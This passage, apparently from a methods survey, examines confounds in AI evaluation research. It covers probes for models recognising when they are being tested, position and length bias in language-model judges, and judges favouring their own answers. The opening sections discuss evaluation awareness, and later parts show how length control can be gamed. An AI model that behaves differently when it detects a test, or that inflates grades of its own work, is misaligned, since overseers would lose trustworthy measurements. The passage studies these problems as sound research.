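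Nayan and colleagues also found an internal signal that persists when questions are reworded. They trained a probe on questions labelled as tests or ordinary use, then tried it on reworded versions of questions that were not in its training data. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though Gemma's accuracy on the reworded questions fell from 58% to 34%, so the probe probably did not depend on exact wording. However, unlike the four groups, the reworded questions did not vary format independently of purpose. The signal could still come from another consistent difference between the two kinds of question, such as subject matter.

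The result from Devbunova's second probe has a similar weakness. Its training and test prompts came from the same four sources, and the probe may have learned to identify those sources by features other than format. For example, the MuTual lines are shorter than the rest, and a language model wrote all the rewritten requests. The drop from 94.5% to 7.2% shows that a probe needn't rely on format, but it is weaker evidence that the probe found a general representation of being tested. A better check would use new sources for all four groups.

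Better labels would also help, since a prompt's origin doesn't establish how the model interpreted it. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model to put a particular symbol in its reply whenever it recognised a test. None of ten linear probes could reliably predict the symbol from the model's earlier activations. Without a system prompt, the symbol appeared in 90.8% of replies to MMLU questions and in none of the replies to HarmBench, a safety benchmark of harmful requests. This model, at least, seems to recognise tests mainly by their resemblance to exam questions.

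### Building the missing condition

Both original comparisons changed two factors at once, so they covered only two of the four possible combinations. In SycEval, late objections named no answer and early ones named one. In the usual probe data, tests looked like benchmarks and user requests looked like chats. Neither rerunning the comparisons nor reanalyzing the existing data supplies the two missing combinations.

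The re-tests suggest a procedure that works for other experiments:

1. Write out the complete prompts for the conditions under comparison, including every earlier message, and mark each difference.
2. For each difference that the experiment isn't about, write a condition that changes it and keeps the feature under study fixed.
3. Give all the conditions the same items, and compare the results item by item.
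4. Look for cases where the suspected feature was already the same on both sides. Its effect should vanish there, as the effect of naming did at SycEval's stronger levels.

Adding one condition can be enough to split a result into two parts, but it does not show whether the parts depend on each other. Gupta and colleagues tested only one of the two missing combinations, because an early objection that names no answer is difficult to write. Their −14.4 points for Llama is therefore the effect of timing when the user names an answer, and the effect could differ when the user names none. Devbunova tested both missing combinations, but doing so meant relying on substitutes for real tests and real requests.

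A new condition can also introduce its own confound. When Devbunova first had user requests rewritten as benchmark questions, some rewrites included the answer, and the standard probe labelled only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation. After Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%.

Adding a condition to control for format usually takes little extra work or compute. In the multiple-choice test of Qwen2.5-3B, it took one extra sentence in the template and 1,640 more model replies, the same number as a rerun of either original condition.

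## Judges that favour a position or a length

When a language model compares two answers, their order and length can affect its choice even if the content is equally good. Researchers call these effects *position bias* and *verbosity bias*. Either bias can make one of two equally good systems look better, and rerunning the comparison does not remove it.

### Comparing answers and scoring them

Many requests to a chat assistant, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no single right answer that a program could check. Having people rate the replies is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 and two other models could replace human raters.

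In *pairwise comparison*, the judge reads a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In *single-answer scoring*, it reads one answer and grades it, for example from 1 to 10. Comparison is better at detecting small differences, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Scoring requires only one judgment per answer, but the scores are likely to shift more when the judge changes.

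Comparing two answers directly and scoring them separately can give different results. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On a typical question, about 95% of the trials gave the same verdict. When the judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that making a judge choose can exaggerate a weak preference. But the answers averaged more than 9 points, so the scale may have had too little room at the top to show real differences.

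Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. For first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random verdicts. These results helped make language-model judges common, although the models are now long out of date.

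The 85% figure also excludes many of the hard cases. Zheng and colleagues counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the order of the answers changed, so excluding ties also removed those verdicts and left 859 of 1,343 votes. They tested helpfulness and largely neglected safety and honesty, so their figures are weak evidence about judges in alignment research.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 newer judges on MT-Bench and found similar raw agreement with people, from 79% to 85%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of the drop probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out and kappa seems to include. Correcting 85% agreement for chance alone, at the paper's rate of one third, would give a kappa of about 0.78.

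### Measuring position bias by swapping the answers

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. To measure it, researchers give the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Suppose the judge must always pick a winner. Let *f* be the share of pairs on which it picks the first answer in both orders, and *s* the share on which it picks the second answer in both. Then

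position bias = P(judge picks the first answer) − 0.5 = (f − s)/2

flip rate = f + s

Differences in quality cancel out in the position bias, because a judge that picks the better answer in both orders picks each position once. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the order decides the winner, and it can be high even when the position bias is zero. If *f* and *s* are both 15%, for example, neither position has an overall advantage, but the order decides the winner in 30% of the pairs.

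*PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve judges by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. The judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second both times in 4.2%. They kept their verdicts after the swap in only 64.8% of comparisons, so the remaining changes presumably involved ties.

Some judges return a number for how far one answer beats the other. *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, splits such scores into a real difference and an order effect:

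real difference = (score with A first − score with B first)/2

order effect = (score with A first + score with B first)/2

Here the score is the first agent's lead over the second. If A leads by 3 points when it comes first, and B leads by 1 point when it comes first, then A is 1 point better and coming first adds 2 points.

An invented example shows what happens without a swap. Two systems are equally good, and the judge picks the first answer 60% of the time. The team's code always puts the new system first, so over 1,000 comparisons the new system wins 60%. The standard error is

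√(0.60 × 0.40/1,000) ≈ 0.0155

which puts the result about 6.5 standard errors above chance. If the team shows each pair in both orders, the new system wins 60% of the time from the first position and 40% from the second, for an average of 50%. The same bias can also hide a loss. A new system that deserved to win only 45% of the time would appear to win 55% if the first position added ten points.

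Early judges had large position biases. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two very similar answers. Claude-v1 picked whichever answer came first in both orders 75.0% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 30.0% of the time. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, Claude-v1's figure fell to 11.2%, so much of its apparent preference for the first position was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

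### Repeatable verdicts that depend on the order

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 150,000 evaluations with 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a set of software-development tasks. They measured *repetition stability*, which is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt several times. They also measured *position consistency*, which is how often a judge prefers the same answer after the two answers swap positions. A third measure shows which position the judge favours, from −1 if it always picks the first answer to 1 if it always picks the second.

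| Judge and test | Repetition stability | Position consistency | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MT-Bench | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, MT-Bench | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DevBench | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, DevBench | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

A judge can give consistent verdicts across reruns and still be biased by the order of the answers. GPT-4o almost never changed its verdict on MT-Bench when the prompt stayed the same, but it changed about a quarter of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. Claude 3 Haiku was fairly repeatable on DevBench, but it preferred the same answer after the swap on fewer than a quarter of the pairs, and it strongly favoured the second answer.

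High repetition stability is also less impressive than it looks, because Shi and colleagues repeated each prompt only three times. With three repeats, a judge that flipped a coin between two answers would score 0.75 on average. But noise can't explain GPT-4o's result, because its judgments hardly varied between repeats.

Newer judges can also be both repeatable and biased. Norman and colleagues ran their judges at temperature zero and found the highest agreement between repeated runs, 0.992, in Qwen 3 8B. A team choosing by repeatability alone would have picked this judge, but it also had the largest position bias of those tested, 0.192, which means that one of the two positions won about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability and 0.125 for bias. Many other judges were much less biased, including Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.004, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083.

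Position bias also depends on the material. Shi and colleagues found that verdicts depended more on order when the answers were closer in quality. This is a problem for alignment experiments that compare a model with a slightly retrained copy, since many of the replies will be close in quality. Low bias on one test also does not guarantee low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on SummEval, a collection of summaries, and found 908 pairs on which its verdict changed with the order. It picked whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one.

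The choice of test pairs may explain why some researchers think position bias has gone away. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; unrelated to the earlier paper of that name) reports a position bias of at most 0.04 for five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. Zheng and colleagues had found in 2023 that judges rated identical answers as ties but were badly biased when the answers were only similar.

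### What swapping and ties leave uncorrected

A team can show the judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of gradings, or choose the order at random for each pair. Random order needs no extra gradings and cancels the bias on average, but it leaves some noise. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), an alignment-training study in which judges ranked five answers at a time, used random order. In its check, the answer in each position ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, compared with 20% if position had no effect.

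Balancing the order does not recover the judgments that the judge failed to make. Suppose a judge decides by position on 30% of pairs and by quality on the rest, and the better system deserves to win 70% of the time. With balanced orders, it wins

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.64

The win rate is still on the correct side of 50%, but its margin has shrunk from 20 points to 14. Because presentation order matters more for some answers than for others, the shrinkage can differ between comparisons. A team that ranks two training methods by their win rates against a common baseline could therefore put the worse one first.

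Zheng and colleagues counted inconsistent verdicts as ties. If the judge must pick a winner and a tie counts as half a win, this gives the same win rate as averaging the two orders. Shi and colleagues accept that the rule is practical but note that it doesn't reduce the bias itself. Leaving ties out limits the result to the pairs on which the judge was consistent. When Claude-v1 judged the similar answers, fewer than a quarter of the pairs met that condition.

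The rule can also make single verdicts less accurate. Soumik tested it on 200 items from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. Agreement with the answer key fell from 83.5% to 76.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 73.4% to 62.3% for GPT-4o. When the verdict changes with the order, one of the two orders gives the right answer, so a single grading is right about half the time. The rule records a tie instead, which is always wrong on these items. On MT-Bench, where people also declare ties, the rule raised agreement by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The loss on clear-cut items matters little for an average over many pairs, but it would matter to a team that used the individual verdicts as training data.

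Neither swapping nor ties can correct for length, because the longer answer is longer in both positions.

### Longer answers and better answers

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. Preferring a longer answer is not always biased, because the extra text may contain an example or a warning the user needs. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes research that splits a win rate into a part independent of length and a part that depends on how much information the answer contains. According to that research, longer answers win mainly because they contain more information.

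Researchers can isolate length bias by lengthening an answer without adding new content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the rephrased items before the originals. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the repetitive version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated the method in *Justice or Prejudice?*. They instructed a language model to expand one of two answers without going beyond its original scope, then recorded whether the judge's choice changed.

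Soumik tested for length bias with two sets of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In another 25, one answer was a complete reply and the other was the same reply cut to roughly 40% of its length. A judge that scores only on quality should prefer the complete replies but not the padded answers.

All five judges chose the complete reply at least 88% of the time, but they differed on the padded pairs. Each judge's score on those pairs is the share on which it picked the longer answer minus the share on which it picked the shorter one. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Claude's preference for concise answers is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so it could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Llama is much too large to be chance. A correction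 that suits one judge may therefore be wrong for another.

Soumik's first analysis confounded length with position by using an answer's position as a stand-in for its length, although the longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs. Soumik later recalculated the scores from the actual lengths.

The evidence is mixed for ordinary answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They warn against generalising from this, because they used one judge prompt and one measure. A correlation near zero is also ambiguous, because an unbiased judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers were better on average.

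Human verdicts on the same answers are a better baseline for measuring length bias than an even split. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people did so in 60.2%. The judges' rate was 14.9 percentage points above an even split but only 4.7 points above the human rate, less than a third as much. People may also favour length for bad reasons, so some of the preference they share with the judges could be bias too.

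### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Its judge is also based on GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the result. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own baseline answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

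Their correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(L) + instruction term)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. L is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict for that model. The function tanh levels off for large values, so very long answers gain little more than long ones. The instruction term accounts for some instructions suiting the model better than others. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set L to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

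In an invented example, the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8, L is 1 and the instruction term is zero. The sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.81, which gives a win rate of 69%. If L is zero, the sum is 0.2 and the win rate is 55%.

The correction narrowed the range for GPT-4 Turbo from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also moved one older version of GPT-4, whose answers were short, up 20 places on the leaderboard. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, where people vote, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With only 38 models in that comparison, the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

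Developers can exploit length control by cutting most of a model's answers to a few characters and leaving only the best at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues shortened GPT-4's answers this way, length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of the length coefficient φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

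The method also adjusts for length without distinguishing padding from substance. If a model wins because its answers are longer and contain more useful information, setting L to zero removes some of the credit it deserves. The method doesn't correct for other features unless researchers add them to the regression. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly preferred answers formatted in Markdown, with headings and lists, to plain text with the same content. A longer answer with more lists could therefore keep part of its unfair advantage.

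### How added length can look like better alignment

Suppose a team trains a model to be more honest, and the main effect is that it restates the question and adds general caveats. The team shows a judge pairs of replies, one from the original model and one from the trained copy, in balanced order, and asks which is more honest. If the judge favours length as much as AlpacaEval's did, the copy could win about 64% of the time, since GPT-4 Turbo reached that rate with a single instruction and no training. On 805 questions, the result would be more than eight standard errors above 50%. It would recur with new questions and new training seeds, because the method lengthens the replies each time.

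Training can also produce the extra length directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a *reward model* scores the language model's replies by predicting which ones people prefer, and training raises those scores. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) replaced the usual reward with one for length alone. The resulting model did about as well as one trained in the standard way when each was compared with the original model in simulated preference tests. The length-only training must also have changed the text in other ways, because the resulting model beat a control that chose the longest of eight replies from the original model, even in cases where its own replies were shorter.

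The team can add a similar control to the honesty experiment by collecting a third set of replies from the original model, instructed to write about as much as the trained copy does. If these replies beat the original model's ordinary ones as often as the trained copy's replies do, the judge's verdicts are not evidence that training improved honesty. If the trained copy still wins against the lengthened replies, length alone can't explain its wins.

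An instruction to write more might add useful content, so someone has to read the extra text. In the sycophancy test, a reply that explains why Canberra and not Sydney is the capital of Australia is longer than one that only says so, and a judge could reasonably prefer it as an answer. But both replies stick to the correct answer, so a judge that only had to decide whether the model caved should grade them the same.

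## Judges that favour their own answers

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. It makes a comparison between the judge's answer and another unfair, even when their order is balanced and their lengths are matched. The bias is hard to measure because a judge should pick its own answer when that answer is better.

Several effects are easy to confuse with self-preference. *Family preference* is a judge's tendency to favour answers from related models, as when a large Qwen model favours a small one. *Self-recognition* is the ability to tell one's own text from other text. A *label effect* is a change in the verdict caused by telling the judge who wrote an answer, whether or not the label is true. These effects can occur separately. For example, a judge may rate its own summaries highly because it writes in the style it rewards, even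 if it cannot identify them as its own.

### Recognising a text and preferring it

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 model wrote summaries of news articles. Each model then saw one of its own summaries next to one by another model or a person, in both orders and without being told who wrote which. In one prompt it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written. GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time.

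Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised recognition above 90% for the other two models. The better a fine-tuned model recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship, so the link was not limited to models trained on recognition. The researchers call this only initial evidence that recognition causes preference.

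Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries, but they argue indirectly that on some articles each model must have preferred its own. If both models judged by quality alone, they would prefer the same summary, and the rates at which each preferred its own would add up to 100%. In the study's data, the two rates added up to more than that.

### Better answers and guesses

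A judge's rate of voting for itself mixes its bias with the quality of its answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write this as

P(judge picks its own answer) = logistic(quality gap + bias)

so a high rate can come from either term. In one of their comparisons, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the Llama model gave the same Qwen answers 50.0%. That looks like mild self-preference. But a panel of three other models put the win rate at 54.5%, which means the Qwen judge had slightly underrated itself. They therefore measure bias as the judge's figure minus the panel's.

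Where an answer key exists, it is a better standard than a panel. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, and looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was right about 97% of the time, so most of its preference for itself was legitimate. But when its own solution was wrong, it still picked it 86% of the time. The researchers call this harmful self-preference and found more of it in stronger models.

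This second figure is also confounded. It covers only questions that the judge answered wrongly, and a model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. If the judge guesses, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the study would record 50% harmful self-preference even though authorship had no effect on its choices.

Guessing also undermines the argument that rates adding up to more than 100% show self-preference. Suppose GPT-4 writes better summaries than Llama 2 and picks its own 80% of the time, while Llama 2 can't tell the difference and picks its own 50% of the time. The rates add up to 130% even though neither model has a self-preference. This is a realistic worry because Llama 2 reversed 89% of its choices when the summaries swapped places.

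### The evaluator-quality baseline

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison between how a judge treats its own mistakes and how it treats other models' mistakes on the same questions.

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right. (On tasks without an answer key, "wrong" means that a neutral judge or panel rated the answer as the worse of the two.)
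2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
3. Find another model, the *proxy*, that also got this question wrong, and put its answer in place of the judge's own. The reference answer stays the same.
4. Record the probability that the judge votes for the proxy's wrong answer. If there are several proxies, average them.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average over all such questions.

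self-preference = average of [P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for proxy's wrong answer)]

A paired t-test then checks whether the average is above zero. A judge that guesses will do so in both conditions, so guessing cancels.

The researchers applied this to 16 models and 9 datasets, following the methods of four earlier papers, including the news summary study and both 2025 studies above. The table shows some of the results, in percent. The third column is calculated from the other two.

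| Judge and test | Votes for own wrong answer | Votes for proxy's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, AlpacaEval | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B, MATH problems | 42.7 | 41.3 | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7 | 31.3 | −12.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

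On average, evaluator uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. About half of the results lost statistical significance.

The first two rows contradict Chen, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger judges are fairer. Under the new baseline, the bias of Qwen2.5-0.5B disappears, while the 14-billion-parameter version has a bias of 9.2 points. They had reported a bias of 41.7 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. But the smaller model chose inferior answers about half the time, whoever had written them, as it would if it picked at random or always chose the same position, so it overrated weak answers in general, including its own.

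So the reported bias in judges, which several groups had reproduced with different tasks and models, was largely an artifact. Each group had improved on the last, first by adding a panel or an answer key. But none had checked how the judge treated another model's mistakes, and a rerun of any of these experiments would have omitted that check too. At least one remedy relied on the same measurement. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that having a judge reason at length before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues included the missing baseline, they found that reasoning helped some judges but seemed to make Qwen models favour themselves more.

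### How far to trust the 89.6%

The figure is an average of percentage reductions, some of which exceed 100% because the difference turned negative. Capping every reduction in the published results at 100% makes little difference, leaving an average of roughly 85%.

More importantly, the average includes many small models that nobody would choose as a judge. The largest models kept much more of their measured bias. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers by 19.3 points on MMLU and by 20.0 on the mathematics problems, although the second figure comes from only 20 questions. The "90% artifact" figure therefore does not mean that a strong judge's bias is negligible.

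The proxies' answers may also differ in quality from the judge's. Both lost to the reference answer, but one may have lost by much more. The proxies for GPT-4 were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer models. GPT-4 may have voted for their summaries more often because those summaries were better, so the negative result in the last row is weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against its own summaries. This problem looks smaller on the other tests. The results were similar when the researchers used only proxies that gave the same wrong answer as the judge or had similar overall accuracy, and when they left out proxies from the judge's own family.

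### Medical answers, rubrics and panels of relatives

Several studies from 2026 use other controls and still find the bias. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. The same eight models then ranked all the answers to each question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers calculated

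rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

where rank 1 is best. Judges placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges placed those same answers, in a list where seven positions is the most an answer can move. All eight judges did this, from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taking away the grading criteria left the average about the same, at 1.26.

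Guessing explains little of this effect. A judge that ranked at random would place every model's answers at 4.5 on average, which would raise poor answers and lower good ones. Guessing could therefore account for some of the effect in the two Qwen models, whose answers had average ranks of 6.5 and 7.0. It can't account for the effect in GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, whose answers had average ranks of 4.3 and 1.9, because it would have moved their answers down. Claude Opus 5 moved its own answers up by almost a full position.

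The result depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 positions higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Scores depend on how strictly a judge grades all answers, so the researchers rely on ranks. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so nobody can yet tell whether the judges ranked their own answers more accurately than the other judges did.

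Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges that gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of several criteria. They measured self-preference by dividing the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own model's failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed unrelated models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

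On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were significantly above 1. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, most judges' ratios were significantly above 1. GPT-5's reached 20, partly because it hardly ever passed other models' faulty code, which made the denominator tiny. The effect on scores is easier to interpret. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of four to five points out of 100 relative to a majority vote of five judges. Two Llama 4 judges judged their own failures more strictly than other models' failures. On IFEval, majority voting reduced the bias but did not remove it.

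Family preference is commonly measured by how much more a judge supports its own family than the others. Like early measures of self-preference, this mixes bias with answer quality. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, with no judge grading its own text. The common measure gave Qwen a bias of 16 points and Yi a bias of zero, but it correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. The researchers instead compared how different judges rated the same family's answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. By this measure, Yi's bias was also 7.6 points, and all four families had a bias of between 3.4 and 8.4 points.

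Adding human verdicts on a subset of the pairs as a control for quality did not weaken the effect. Those verdicts were noisy, since the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with guessing by excluding any judge that could not pick the better answer in clear cases. The remaining judges compared answers treated as equal in quality because their average scores from two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Several of the most capable judges still favoured their own answers. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.66, so some of the pairs were probably unequal.

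### What an authorship label does

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to finding no self-preference. The researchers removed differences in writing style by having each of ten models pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times. The models then graded all 300 selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. The selections differed enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made a given selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

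Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, more than a point on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. The researchers therefore fitted a model of the form

score = self-preference + judge's strictness + selector's quality + quality of this selection + noise

With all ten judges, this gave a self-preference of 0.18 points. Two of the judges had hardly varied their scores, and without them the estimate was 0.003, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.06. Dropping judges after seeing their scores can bias the result, but a second analysis that kept all ten and let the effect differ between judges also found no significant average effect. It did find large differences between judges, so an average near zero could still include some judges that favour their own selections and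 others that mark them down.

The researchers then took pairs of selections that a judge had scored almost equally, one its own and one not. They told the judge that each was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The label changed the average score by 0.43 points, while the true source changed it by 0.02. Most judges raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. When the judges scored research proposals instead of story elements, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility, so it doesn't simply make a judge more generous.

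When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on the news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own label, though only in one of the two article collections. In the medical study, showing every model's name reduced the rank bias slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names would not have removed any of it. The results might differ because the phrase "your own" clearly refers to the judge, whereas a judge may not connect a product name with itself. Neither study tested this explanation.

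### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study subtracts. Suppose a model wrongly answers that a certain drug is safe in pregnancy and, as a judge, ranks that answer highly regardless of its source, while judges that don't make this mistake rank it lower. Ansari and colleagues' measure would count this as self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues' measure would not, provided that another model had made the same mistake, because the judge would accept the error from either model.

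The programming results are ambiguous in the same way. GPT-5's code may fail because of something GPT-5 overlooked when writing it and overlooks again when grading it. Pombal and colleagues tried to rule this out by grouping the code according to how accurately all 12 judges had graded it. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero in the group that was easiest to grade. The grouping controls for code that is hard to grade in general, but not for mistakes that GPT-5 in particular tends to miss.

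Whether a shared blind spot counts as self-preference depends on the claim. Someone who argues that models recognise and protect their own work has to exclude it. Someone who wants a fair benchmark has a problem either way. In an invented case, a model beats a rival on half the questions. As the judge, it credits itself on 95% of the questions it won and, because it can't see its own errors, on 42% of those it lost. It will report a win rate of

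0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.42 = 0.685

which is 18.5 points too high without any favouritism towards itself. The real figure in Roytburg and colleagues' data was similar, with judges overstating their own win rates by 17.5 points. The artifact lay in attributing that error to authorship, and the score was wrong all the same.

Familiar wording may explain part of the remaining bias. In the panels of related models, judges found text from their own family more predictable, assigning it about twice the probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Adjusting for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, although Awuni and colleagues caution that this correlation does not establish a cause. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in a common style, the measured bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. This is weaker evidence, because rewriting could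 also have changed how often that judge guessed.

Chae and colleagues found that a judge did not favour its own selections. They take this as evidence against familiarity as the cause of the bias, because a judge's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But every selection in their study used the same ready-made sentences, so the judge had no model's wording to recognise or prefer. The null result fits the view that wording drives the bias at least as well as it fits the view that the bias is a measurement error. It is weak evidence about judges that grade ordinary prose.

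The size of the effect in today's leading judges is still in dispute. Most of the judges in the baseline study were open models from 2024, and the largest of them showed the largest remaining biases. The medical study used much newer models but had no answer key and no matched mistakes. An experiment could address both studies' limits by giving a current judge three wrong answers, each paired with the same correct answer: its own, another model's with the same error, and its own reworded by a third model. If the judge chose the other model's answer less often than its own, the shared mistake couldn't explain the preference. If it chose the reworded answer just as rarely, the wording would be the likely reason.

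## The wording of the judge's instructions and the choice of judge

A judge also works from a prompt, so the wording of its instructions can change its verdicts, just as a template can change a target model's answers. The choice of judge model also affects them. Balancing the order of the answers or matching their lengths doesn't correct for either effect.

### Twelve judge prompts, one definition of harm

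In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how the wording of the judge prompt affects the classification of responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Six target models answered each request once. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then classified the responses under 12 judge prompts, producing 28,812 judgments.

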